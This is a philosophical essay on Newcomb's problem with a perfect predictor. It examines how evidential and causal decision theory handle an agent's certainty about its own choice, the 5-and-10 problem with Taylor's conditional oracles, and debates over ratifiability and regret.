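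Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, describes a disagreement between Lewis and Terence Horgan over the same point. Lewis holds the past fixed when he asks what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Horgan holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so if she had taken both boxes instead of one, the opaque box would have been empty. He argues that she is virtually certain that the predictor is right, and so should ignore possibilities in which it is wrong. The step from almost perfect to perfect makes no difference to either of them, because Horgan's argument requires only virtual certainty and Lewis would take both boxes at any level of accuracy.

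In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) defines an infallible predictor as one that is certainly actually correct, and argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference. He attributes the belief that it does to a well-documented cognitive illusion, presumably the certainty effect, since he cites Maurice Allais's 1953 article on choice under risk.

In a common version of Allais's example, people choose between a certain million and a gamble that offers an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many choose the certain million, but many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so no way of valuing the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected value. People give too much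 weight to eliminating the last 1% of risk.

Someone who takes both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate for each act, but one box when it is 100% accurate, seems to be making the same mistake. For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing is already far better at 99%, with an expected value of $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing. At 100%, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. For a causal decision theorist, two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases. Neither theory gives this person a reason to switch, and Ahmed's criticism of her looks right.

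The LessWrong commenter also said that perfection matters, but the criticism doesn't refute his reason. An imperfect predictor's errors could be concentrated in very rare acts, so the agent can infer the accuracy for each act from the overall accuracy only if the predictor is perfect. Perfection loses this advantage once she learns the accuracy for each act, conditional on everything she knows about herself.

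His position is weaker if he means that the advice changes only when the predictor becomes perfect. In the two-character model, an agent with a fixed doubt about her character should switch to one-boxing well before that. She should switch at about 99.9% accuracy if her doubt is one in a million, and 62% accuracy is enough if her doubt is one in a thousand.

If an agent gives each act a nonzero probability and is certain that the forecast is actually correct, in Ahmed's sense, EDT advises her to take one box. The exception is an agent who has no doubt about what she will do. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she can also be certain that the predictor has foreseen this, and still believe that the forecast would have been wrong if she had taken only one.

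## What happens if she is already certain what she will do?

Suppose Alf, who was 99% sure that he would take both boxes, becomes completely certain of it. His probability of taking one box, p, is now zero, and he is also certain that the perfect predictor has left the opaque box empty. P(full | one box) becomes 0/0, so V(one box) is undefined, while V(both boxes) is still $1,000. Under EDT, he should choose the act with the highest V. That was one-boxing, by $999,000, at every p above zero, but now only two-boxing has a V, and he already expects to do that. EDT therefore gives him no reason to switch.

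If Beth is certain that she will take one box, V(one box) is $1,000,000 and V(both boxes) is undefined, the reverse of Alf's case. She still takes one box, but no longer because it has a higher V than taking both. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that whenever deliberation ends in certainty, the chosen act has a V and its competitors don't. CDT avoids the problem because U uses the unconditional probability of a full box, which is 0 for Alf and 1 for Beth.

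People have whims and lapses, so perhaps nobody is ever this certain, but a computer program might be. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that can describe its deterministic world accurately enough to give probability zero to every act it will not perform. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that this is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which treats beliefs as probabilities. The theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a known program will do.

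An agent could also become certain by reasoning about her own choice. Skyrms describes an agent who knows that she will maximise U and how she would break a tie. In Newcomb's problem she can foresee that she will take both boxes, so her probability of one-boxing has to be zero from the start. An evidential decision theorist can face a similar problem with one-boxing. She works out that one-boxing has the higher V, knows that she will act on this, and becomes certain that she will take one box. V(both boxes), which she needed to reach that conclusion, is now undefined.

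### Approaching certainty from small doubts

One repair is to use the limits of V as p approaches 0 or 1. At every p strictly between 0 and 1, p cancels, so V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The limits therefore have the same values. If Alf and Beth use these limits, EDT recommends one-boxing to both, and one-boxing is the only stable choice.

Spohn uses this method in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) for games in which the players' choices are correlated. He replaces a probability distribution that contains zeros with a sequence of distributions that contain none and converge to it. But the answer can depend on which sequence is used. If the predictor foresees a share c of Alf's slips, P(full | one box) is c however rare the slips become. The limit favours one-boxing if c is 1 and two-boxing if c is 0, as with the judge of character.

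Spohn counts a distribution as an equilibrium if at least one suitable sequence supports it. By that standard, being certain of two-boxing and being certain of one-boxing would both be equilibria in Newcomb's problem. The first qualifies because in one such sequence anyone who slips into one-boxing gets nothing, and the second because in another anyone who slips into two-boxing gets only the thousand.

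Skyrms's work gives a reason to keep c at 1. Imagine an agent who starts out undecided but certain that the forecast will be right. A bet that pays $1 if the forecast is wrong is worth nothing to her, so she would give it away. If she later came to think there was a 5% chance of a wrong forecast, she would pay five cents to buy the bet back, and would be five cents poorer whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and many take it as a sign of incoherent beliefs. To avoid it, she must never raise a probability from zero. Her probability of a wrong forecast therefore stays at zero while she deliberates, and P(full | one box) stays at 1 until she becomes certain of two-boxing.

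Skyrms used this argument to show that the limits of V need not agree with U. In his example, a "nice demon" that is never wrong predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. The agent gets 1 for the first act if the demon predicted it, 2 for the second if the demon predicted that, and nothing if the act and the prediction differ. V stays at 1 for the first act and 2 for the second throughout. But if the agent somehow settles on the first act, U ends up at 1 for that act and 0 for the other. V and U disagree in the same way in Newcomb's problem when an agent becomes certain of one-boxing, since U still favours taking both boxes.

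The betting argument applies to someone who moves from doubt to certainty. It makes things harder for an Alf who was certain all along, because it also rules out his raising his own p from zero. The limit may favour one-boxing, but he can't coherently come to expect that he will one-box.

### Agents that never reach zero

An agent might be designed so that the problem never comes up. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes an idealised agent that predicts its own acts and observations, and chooses by a form of EDT. Its starting beliefs give every finite history of acts and observations some probability, so it never divides by zero. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an act very close to zero.

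*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also requires every act to have a nonzero probability in its formal version of Newcomb's problem, and concludes that the predictor's error rate must be above zero. That conclusion seems too strong if the aim is only to avoid 0/0, because an undecided agent can give both acts a nonzero probability and still give a wrong forecast zero probability. The error rate has to be positive only if each act must remain possible given each state of the box.

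Another option is to act at random now and then. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, and suggest that an agent too sure of what it will do should do something else. If the predictor foresees even these random acts, an agent that one-boxes at random will find the million, and V is the same as before.

Random acts are a poor guide if the predictor can't foresee them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an amazing judge of character. A single random theft might go well for her, since the interviewer could not have predicted it, but he would not hire her if she were the sort of person who steals. Similarly, an agent that learned about one-boxing only from random acts the predictor couldn't foresee would find an empty box each time and conclude that one-boxing pays nothing.

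### Supplying the missing probability directly

The other repairs don't need a sequence. Ordinary probability theory defines a conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional ones, so it is undefined when the denominator is zero. Popper functions take conditional probabilities as basic instead. According to *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016), their main attraction is that they recover intuitively sensible conditional probabilities that the standard theory leaves undefined. For example, in a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, each ticket has probability zero. Yet if we learn that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, it seems obvious that each has a one in two chance.

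Alf, however, gives one-boxing a probability of 0, so his unconditional probabilities don't constrain P(full | one box), which can take any value from 0 to 1. He is certain that the forecast matches his act and that the box is empty. These beliefs can't both be true if he takes one box, so he has to decide what to keep when he supposes that he does.

If he keeps the predictor right, the box is full and V(one box) is $1,000,000. If he keeps the contents fixed, the box is empty and V(one box) is zero. Beth has to make the same choice when she supposes that she takes both boxes. Here are the results:

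| | Alf, certain of both boxes: V(one box) | Alf: V(both boxes) | Beth, certain of one box: V(one box) | Beth: V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | undefined | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | undefined |
| Limit from small doubts, with the predictor always right | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Direct definition, predictor kept right | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Direct definition, contents kept fixed | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

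The last row reverses the verdict. Alf stays with two boxes because one would get him nothing. Beth is certain that the million is there, and on the supposition that she takes both boxes it is still there, so EDT tells her to take the extra thousand. Two-boxing is now the only choice that survives certainty. (These are also the numbers that a causal decision theorist would use to test whether each act is ratifiable.)

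Intermediate values are possible too. EDT favours one box whenever P(full | one box) exceeds P(full | both boxes) by more than 0.001, so Alf should switch if he puts P(full | one box) above 0.001, and Beth should stay if she puts P(full | both boxes) below 0.999.

### What should stay fixed?

Suppose a hotel has a carpet in its lift that shows the day of the week, and the staff change it every midnight without fail. A guest is certain that it is Monday, so she is certain that the carpet says Monday, although she hasn't been in the lift today. If she now supposes that it is Tuesday, she should surely suppose that the carpet says Tuesday too. She believed it said Monday only because she believed it was Monday, and she has set that belief aside. If she had seen the carpet say Monday that morning, she might instead conclude that the staff had forgotten to change it.

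Alf is like the guest who hasn't seen the carpet. He thinks the box is empty because he expects to take both boxes and trusts the predictor to have foreseen it. If he supposes that he takes only one, he loses his reason for thinking the box is empty but keeps his reasons for trusting the predictor. An evidential decision theorist asks what she would believe on learning that she was performing the act, so she should normally still believe that the predictor is right. She would need independent evidence about the box, such as a look inside, to conclude that the predictor was wrong.

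The usual argument for keeping the contents fixed is causal, since the box is already full or empty and nothing Alf does now can change that. Gibbard and Harper read the claim about what would have happened if he had taken one box this way, and a causal decision theorist can accept this reading for every act. But it would be odd for an evidential decision theorist to accept it only for acts of probability zero. If Alf thought there was a one in a billion chance that he would take one box, EDT would have him use P(full | one box) = 1. If he kept the contents fixed once that chance fell to zero, V(one box) would drop from $1,000,000 to nothing. It's hard to see what evidence he could have gained to justify this drop.

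The jump also limits how much the reversal matters, because keeping the contents fixed changes the advice only when the probability of one-boxing is exactly 0 or exactly 1. If Beth is certain she will take one box, she may prefer to take both for the extra thousand. But once she has even the slightest doubt, the ordinary ratio is defined again and one-boxing is $999,000 ahead. The same is true for Alf if he has any doubt that he will take both.

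One evidential argument for keeping the contents fixed requires an imperfect predictor. Alf might think he would take one box only if a cosmic ray hit his brain after the scan. Taking one box would then be evidence of a cosmic ray, not of a full box. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar case against EDT. Their agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays damage it. Conditional on the better act, it expects to be damaged and to pay a significant sum to be reset, so EDT may rank the worse act first. They conclude that undefined probabilities are only part of the problem, because a well-defined probability can also mislead when it reflects what would cause a strange act rather than what the act would achieve.

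In Newcomb's problem, the definition of a perfect predictor can determine whether two-boxing is stable. If the agent is certain that the prediction matches her act whichever act she performs, she must assume that the predictor would still be right if she took one box. Two-boxing is then unstable even if she is certain she will do it. Under Ahmed's weaker definition of infallibility, she may instead assume that the boxes' contents would stay the same. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) presents Newcomb's problem as a lesson in making such dependencies explicit, and proposes a decision theory, distinct from both EDT and CDT, that recommends one-boxing.

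### The 5 and 10 problem

An agent's certainty about its own choice causes trouble even without a predictor. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. Its model of the world assigns probability 1 to its taking the $5. To evaluate taking the $10, it has to condition on an event of probability zero, so its estimate of the payoff could be any number. If that estimate is below $5, the program takes the $5. Its prediction of its own choice was correct, and because it never takes the $10, its wrong estimate for the $10 is never corrected.

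Demski and Garrabrant describe a version that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The program looks for a proof of what it would get from each bill. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If S were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So S would be true if it were provable, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. S is therefore provable, and a program that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

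People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may find it bizarre to imagine taking the $5, and may even think "I'd have to be blind!", as Demski and Garrabrant put it. But she still sees that taking the $5 would leave her with less money. The program's strange beliefs about the $10 do more damage because it is certain that it will take the $5.

Adding some uncertainty doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the program assigns a 95% probability to facing this problem, the same false proof can still arise within that 95%.

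### Taylor's conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* offers a fix for the version with probabilities. She noticed that the bad equilibrium, in which the program takes the $5 because it expects to, is extremely unstable, because if the program gives any probability to taking the $10, its estimates for both bills become exactly right.

Her program consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that compares two conditional probabilities and reports which is larger. Payoffs in her model are 0 or 1, so taking the $10 counts as winning and taking the $5 as losing. The program asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, and follows the answer. To avoid dividing, the oracle can multiply both sides out. It must answer "ten" if

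P(win and take ten) × P(take five) > P(win and take five) × P(take ten)

and "five" if the inequality runs the other way. If the program is certain to take the $5, both sides are zero. The oracle may then give any answer, including "five", which makes the program take the $5 and keeps the bad equilibrium going.

Let r be the probability of taking the $10, where 0 < r < 1. The left side is r × (1 − r), which is positive. The right side is 0 × r, because taking the $5 never wins. So the oracle must answer "ten", even if r is one in a trillion.

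Taylor turns this into a condition on the oracle. The oracle's answers affect what the program does, so they must be correct given that the program receives them. She calls a probability distribution over oracles reflective if it meets a strict version of this requirement. Roughly, it must be the limit of nearby distributions that give every possible oracle some probability, and the correct answers for those nearby distributions must converge to the answers it gives. "Five" fails this test because the correct answer in every nearby distribution is "ten".

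Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists and that, under any such distribution, the program takes the $10 with probability 1. The program can therefore be certain of its choice and still compare it soundly with the alternative. She likens this to trembling-hand equilibrium, where a strategy must still make sense if players have a small chance of making mistakes.

The repair works less well for decisions with three or more acts. Taylor first treated these as a chain of two-way choices, then added a note that this sometimes fails. Suppose the first stage can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second stage, which can take 1/2 or 1. The second stage may choose 1/2 if, in the nearby distributions, choosing 1 happens to be correlated with the first stage taking 0. The oracle ensures that the acts can be compared, but whether the comparison is sensible also depends on what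 the rare acts are correlated with.

### From dollar bills to Newcomb's boxes

Taylor's theorem is about the 5 and 10 problem, but its proof carries over to Newcomb's problem if the perfect predictor works in the right way. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program and gives it the same oracle. The copy gets the same answer as the agent, so the forecast is right even when the answer is a rare one. Dividing the payoffs by 1,001,000 to fit Taylor's scale gives about 0.999 for one-boxing with a full box and 0.001 for two-boxing with an empty one. If r is the probability of one-boxing in a nearby distribution, the oracle compares

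0.999 × r × (1 − r) with 0.001 × (1 − r) × r

The left side is larger for every r between 0 and 1, so the oracle must answer "one box". Certainty of two-boxing therefore fails the test, and the agent ends up certain that it will take one box.

The result is different if the predictor predicts only whether the agent is more likely than not to take one box. In nearby distributions where one-boxing is very rare, this predictor leaves the opaque box empty nearly every time, so the agent can find it empty even when it takes only that box. The oracle can then correctly answer "both boxes", and certain two-boxing remains possible. Taylor's repair, like the limit from small doubts, favours one-boxing only if the predictor can predict rare acts as well as common ones.

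The 5 and 10 problem can't show whether that is the right thing to assume, because a $10 bill is worth $10 whether or not anyone foresaw that the program would take it. An agent that keeps the contents of the world fixed when it supposes an unexpected act will also see that the $10 is better. But the same agent will take both boxes if it is in Alf's place, certain that the opaque box is empty.

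## Once she has decided on one box, would she rather take both?

Suppose Beth has decided to take one box and is certain that the perfect predictor foresaw it. She then believes that the million is in the opaque box, and the $1,000 is still in the other box in front of her. If she would now rather take both boxes, something seems to be wrong with her decision, even though EDT recommended it.

Richard Jeffrey, who set out a version of EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), turned this thought into a test in the book's second edition (1983). Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest V isn't always the right one, but he wanted to correct the theory without using the notion of a cause. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative to someone who has finally decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's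 motto: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Ratificationism is the view that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones.

### Skyrms's definition

Jeffrey's definition was informal, and Skyrms made it precise. To test an act A against a rival B, take the probabilities the agent would have if she chose A, and use them to work out the value of B:

U(B given A) = P(full | A) × D(B and full) + P(empty | A) × D(B and empty)

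A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every rival B. U(A given A) is the same thing as V(A), so the chosen act gets its ordinary evidential value. Its rivals don't, because their values depend on what the choice of A indicates about the box. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| Supposing that she chooses | U(one box) | U(both boxes) | Is the choice ratifiable? |
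|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | No |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 | Yes |

Only two-boxing is ratifiable, which is the opposite of the verdict on reflective stability. EDT compares the $1,000,000 in the table's top row with the $1,000 in the bottom row, and the contents of the box differ between those rows. The ratifiability test compares the two numbers within a row, where the contents are the same. Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in each row, however accurate the predictor is.

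Replacing U with V in the definition of ratifiability doesn't produce a useful variant. If the agent is certain she will choose A, V is undefined for the alternatives. If she is only confident she will, the variant is the same as the test of reflective stability, which one-boxing passes. Beth's choice can therefore be both stable and unratifiable.

Skyrms shows that his version does what a causal decision theorist would want. If an agent chooses a ratifiable act, performs it and updates her beliefs on having done so, the act maximises U relative to her updated beliefs. But more than one act can be ratifiable. With the nice demon, for example, each of the two acts is best supposing she chooses it, although one pays twice as much as the other.

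### Slips between deciding and acting

Jeffrey himself made the comparison by separating the decision from the act. Beth might decide on one box and still take both, for example because someone jogs her arm. The mishaps Jeffrey mentions include a cerebral haemorrhage and a secret dose of sodium pentothal. A change of mind wouldn't count, because it would be a new decision.

This lets him use ordinary conditional probabilities without causal notions. Suppose Beth has decided on one box. We can then compare how much she should expect if she takes one box and if she takes both. The second amount depends on whether the opaque box would be full if she changed course at the last moment and took both. It would be full if the predictor forecasts her decision, but empty if it forecasts her act, because it would have foreseen the change.

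| Her decision | What she then does | Payoff if the forecast tracks the decision | Payoff if the forecast tracks the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both boxes | Takes one box | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the predictor forecasts Beth's decision, then once she has decided on one box she would do better to slip and take both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable and two-boxing is. If the predictor forecasts her act instead, she has every reason to hope she doesn't slip. One-boxing is then ratifiable and two-boxing isn't, because someone who decided on both boxes but slipped and took only one would find the million.

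Now suppose the predictor always foresees Beth's decision but foresees only a share h of her slips. After deciding on one box, she can expect 1,000,000 from taking one and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000h from taking both. After deciding on both, she can expect 1,000 from taking both and 1,000,000h from taking one. One-boxing is therefore ratifiable if h is at least 0.001, and two-boxing is ratifiable if h is at most 0.001. Alf faced the same threshold with a judge who foresaw some of his lapses, though that judge read his character rather than a decision.

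A perfect predictor, as defined here, predicts the act itself, so one-boxing is the only choice that passes Jeffrey's test, as the LessWrong commenter said. (If Beth is certain that she never slips, the value of slipping is undefined.) Skyrms's test has the opposite result because, under it, taking both boxes after choosing one isn't further evidence about the forecast.

### The prisoner and her clone

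This dependence on slips led Jeffrey to give up ratificationism. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested the case that persuaded him, a prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners separately. If both confess, each serves four years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is better whatever the other does. But the prisoners are so alike that each treats her own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so V is higher for silence, with an expected sentence of about one year, compared with about four for confessing.

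Jeffrey thought that confessing was right, and at first his test gave this result. He assumed that once a prisoner has decided, her actual choice gives her no further evidence about what the other prisoner will do. If she has decided to confess, she can expect about four years for confessing and ten for staying silent. If she has decided to stay silent, she can expect to go free if she confesses and to serve a year if she doesn't. She would rather confess in either case, so only confessing is ratifiable.

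Van Fraassen changed the case so that the slips match as well. Whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after she has decided to would probably stop her double too. If she has decided to confess but stays silent, the other has probably done the same, so she can expect one year instead of four. If she has decided to stay silent but confesses, she can expect four years instead of one. Now only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was right, so he concluded that his test had failed. He had claimed that it gives the right solution in many of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added "(alas! not all)" to that claim just before the book went to press.

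Sobel doubts that the clone case is natural. Decisions are final, so the slips have to come from things like strokes and drugs, and it's hard to see why one prisoner would have a stroke exactly when the other did. This doubt has less force in Newcomb's problem, where only one person has to slip and the predictor only has to foresee it. That might be very difficult, but a predictor that can't do it isn't a perfect predictor of acts.

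Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober, who defended EDT, gave a different answer to cases like van Fraassen's: a person facing a real decision must regard the direction of any slip as random. They argued that if outside forces will make her act agree with the other prisoner's whatever she decides, she has little use for a theory of rational choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that matching slips rarely determine her act regardless of her decision. If Beth carries out 99 decisions in 100 and the predictor foresees the one slip, she still has an ordinary decision to make, which a theory of choice should cover.

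Sobel's own objection to ratificationism doesn't involve a clone. A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal message that would make her go and get popcorn if and only if there is some. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. If she had decided to go, she would expect to find some, so she would be glad to go. If she had decided to stay but found herself going anyway, she would conclude that the message had worked on her and that there was popcorn. So going is ratifiable and staying is not. Sobel thinks she should clearly stay in her seat. Evidential decision theorists can dispute that, as they dispute the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Jeffrey couldn't, because he had introduced the ratifiability test to avoid verdicts like the one in favor of going.

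### What she can know about her own choice

Skyrms's version of ratifiability doesn't depend on slips, and he used it to prove a lemma about self-knowledge. The lemma concerns an agent who will learn one of a finite number of things before she chooses, if only by sitting and thinking. She knows that she will update her beliefs and then choose an act with the highest U, and she knows which act that would be in each case, including how she would break a tie. According to the lemma, she must already be sure that she will choose an act that is ratifiable now.

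Suppose someone looks out of the window before she leaves home, and takes an umbrella if it is drizzling or pouring but not if it is dry. If we learn only that she took the umbrella, we can infer that it was drizzling or pouring. Taking it was the best choice in either case, so it is also the best choice on average across the two.

The proof generalises this to any act the agent might choose. She chooses an act exactly when she has learned one of the things that would lead her to choose it. After learning any one of them, the act would have at least as high a U for her as its rivals. Given only that she has chosen it, the U of each act is an average over those cases, with the same weights for every act. The chosen act therefore still has at least as high a U as its rivals, so it is ratifiable. An act that isn't ratifiable must have a probability of zero.

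In Newcomb's problem, this leaves only two-boxing, so an agent who knows that she maximises U must be sure from the start that she will take both boxes. If the predictor is perfect, she must also be sure that the opaque box is empty. V and U can't conflict for her, because V is undefined for one-boxing.

The agent can't always have the knowledge that the lemma requires. Skyrms describes a mean demon that punishes her for doing what it predicted. If it predicted the first act, she loses 50 by doing that act and nothing by doing the second. If it predicted the second, she loses 100 by doing that act and nothing by doing the first. Neither act is ratifiable, so she can't know both that she will maximise U and how she will break ties. If she doesn't know how she will break ties, her only consistent state is to give the first act a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, so that each has an expected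 loss of about 33.

Now suppose that the agent knows she will maximise V. She can't simply reuse the proof, because the averaging step fails. The act she supposes is evidence about what she has learned, so the weights in the average differ from act to act. For example, when Charles faces the fallible judge of character, taking one box has the higher V while he doesn't know whether he is an Alf or a Beth, but taking both would have the higher V whichever he learned he was.

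With a perfect predictor, this reversal can't happen, because V favours one box as long as she gives each act some probability. She can therefore foresee that she will take one box, and if she is sure that she will carry out her decision, she becomes certain of it. Certainty of two-boxing would also be consistent, but only in the weak sense that no other act would have a higher V. If she knows that she maximises U, she can consistently predict only one act in Newcomb's problem, but if she knows that she maximises V, she can consistently predict either, unless she also has a way of assigning values to acts of probability zero. If she assigns those values by taking the limit as her doubt about her choice shrinks to zero, with the predictor always right, only certainty of one-boxing is consistent.

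She doesn't need such a repair if she sometimes slips. Suppose she knows that she will decide by V, that she carries out 99% of her decisions, and that the predictor foresees her slips. She is then 99% sure that she will take one box, and the values of both acts are defined. Her rule recommends the act she expects to perform, so knowing how she chooses doesn't upset her choice. Jeffrey agrees in *Decision*, a later text, that with a perfect match between prediction and act, one box remains preferable up to the moment of decision. He found it very hard to believe that such a match could exist, and by then he doubted that Newcomb problems are decisions at all.

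### Where causation comes in

An evidential decision theorist who fails Skyrms's test can object that it isn't a test of her theory. To apply it, she has to keep the contents of the box fixed while she supposes that she takes both, and her rule gives her no reason to do that.

Which acts are ratifiable depends on how the states are described. So far the states have been "full" and "empty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an equally accurate table in which they are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Taking one box pays 1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong. Taking both pays 1,000 if it is right and 1,001,000 if it is wrong. Suppose Beth chooses one box and is certain that the forecast is right. Keeping that state fixed, she gets 1,000,000 from one box and 1,000 from both. The payoffs are the same if she supposes that she chooses both,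 so one-boxing is the only ratifiable act under this description.

The usual reason for rejecting these states is causal. Beth has no influence on whether the box is full, but once the forecast has been made, her act determines whether the forecast is right. Skyrms accepts that his definition needs this sort of judgement about which propositions the agent can make true by acting, and then which states lie outside her influence. He adds that anyone who has worked this out can choose the act with the highest U, so ratifiability isn't needed to rescue EDT from Newcomb's problem. He values ratifiability more for the questions it raised about deliberation and its links to game theory.

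In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) defines ratifiability in causal terms. An act is causally ratifiable if it maximises U on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it. Joyce defends CDT and doesn't find Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism compelling, but he agrees with the evidentialist that valid ratificationist arguments presuppose CDT. They therefore have little power to persuade someone who rejects CDT. Beth's choice is unratifiable because she ranks acts by V, and the two sides disagree about whether she should.

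### Regretting every choice

The two-boxer may have a simpler objection to Beth, which is that once she has decided on one box, knowing that there is $1,000 in the other, she will surely wish she had decided to take that one too. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, states the idea without using U or V. His principle is that it is irrational to make a decision if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret not having made a different one. He thinks one-boxing violates this principle and two-boxing doesn't.

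Pruss then describes a case in which someone would regret every choice. There are two opaque boxes, A and B, and you may take one of them. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box it thinks you won't take. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. If it is right 60% of the time whichever box you choose, then as soon as you settle on A, you will think B has a 60% chance of holding the money and wish you had chosen B. The same reasoning would make you regret settling on B. Pruss points out that such a predictor is realistic, since a friend might well guess your choice with better than even odds.

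He is inclined to treat the case as a counterexample to his principle, and he offers a weaker one, that learning you have *rationally* made a decision never immediately makes regret rationally required. He can then say that choosing A is neither rational nor irrational, and that the same is true of choosing B. In Newcomb's problem, the weaker principle implies only that one-boxing isn't rational, so it no longer directly supports two-boxing.

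Joyce considers a different way of weakening the ban on regret. On this version, you can't rationally make a choice you know you would regret if there is an alternative you wouldn't regret. Pruss's two boxes are not a counterexample to the weaker ban, because they offer no such alternative. The weaker ban still rules out one-boxing, because two-boxing is an alternative you wouldn't regret.

But a case in Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, makes trouble for Joyce's condition too. You may open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive one cent. A perfect or nearly perfect predictor has prepared the boxes as follows:

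| | Forecast: black | Forecast: white | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the black box | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Open the white box | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Open neither | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

If you open the black box or the white one, you will wish you had opened the other. If you open neither, you will be content, because both are probably empty. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option. Yet Schwarz, who favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, thinks opening neither clearly isn't the only rational choice, because anyone who opens a box can be sure of at least a dollar.

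An evidentialist might ask why being sure of a dollar matters here if being sure of a million doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can reply, without relying on what her choice indicates, that opening at least one of the boxes has a higher U than leaving both shut, unless she is already almost certain that the predictor forecast "neither". But she is then relying on U alone and has given up the ban on regret.

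Some causal decision theorists keep ratifiability as a supplement to U. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, describes a rule of William Harper's on which the agent discards the unratifiable options and then picks the one with the highest expected utility from those that remain. Armendt rejects such additions. He discusses a case in which the agent can choose A, B or C, and a reliable predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C:

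| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If she chose A, she would expect a forecast of "not C" and prefer B, and if she chose C, she would prefer A. But B has the highest U only if her initial probability for a forecast of C is below 1/3. C has the highest U between 1/3 and 1/2, and A does above 1/2. Harper and Eells thought that she should choose B whatever her initial probability. Armendt thinks that she should choose the option with the highest U given her current probabilities, and that if she learns something new by deliberating, she should use that too. He thinks a ratifiable choice is just one that she would remain happy with, which is pleasant when it is also the right choice.

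If causal decision theorists can reasonably choose an act they expect to regret, Beth's regret alone can't show that one-boxing is irrational. That leaves only the argument from dominance, which she had already heard. She also may not feel any regret. When she learns that she has decided on one box, she learns that she is about to be a millionaire, and if she imagines having decided on both, she may well picture an empty box.

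### If the forecast would have been right anyway

Game theorists have developed Beth's way of imagining the alternative into an equilibrium concept. In a standard Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing her own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Skyrms treats ratifiability as a single-agent version of this. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) drop the requirement that the other choices stay the same. Their players assume that if they had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen that choice and responded to it.

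In one simple game, for example, Peter can either walk away, which leaves him and Mary with 0 each, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, and they each get 1, or cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. On the standard analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. Under perfect prediction, the players first rule out any outcome that they would have prevented if they had foreseen it. Mary cheating is one such outcome, because Peter would have foreseen it and walked away. He is left with a choice between 0 and 1, so he trusts her, and she cooperates.

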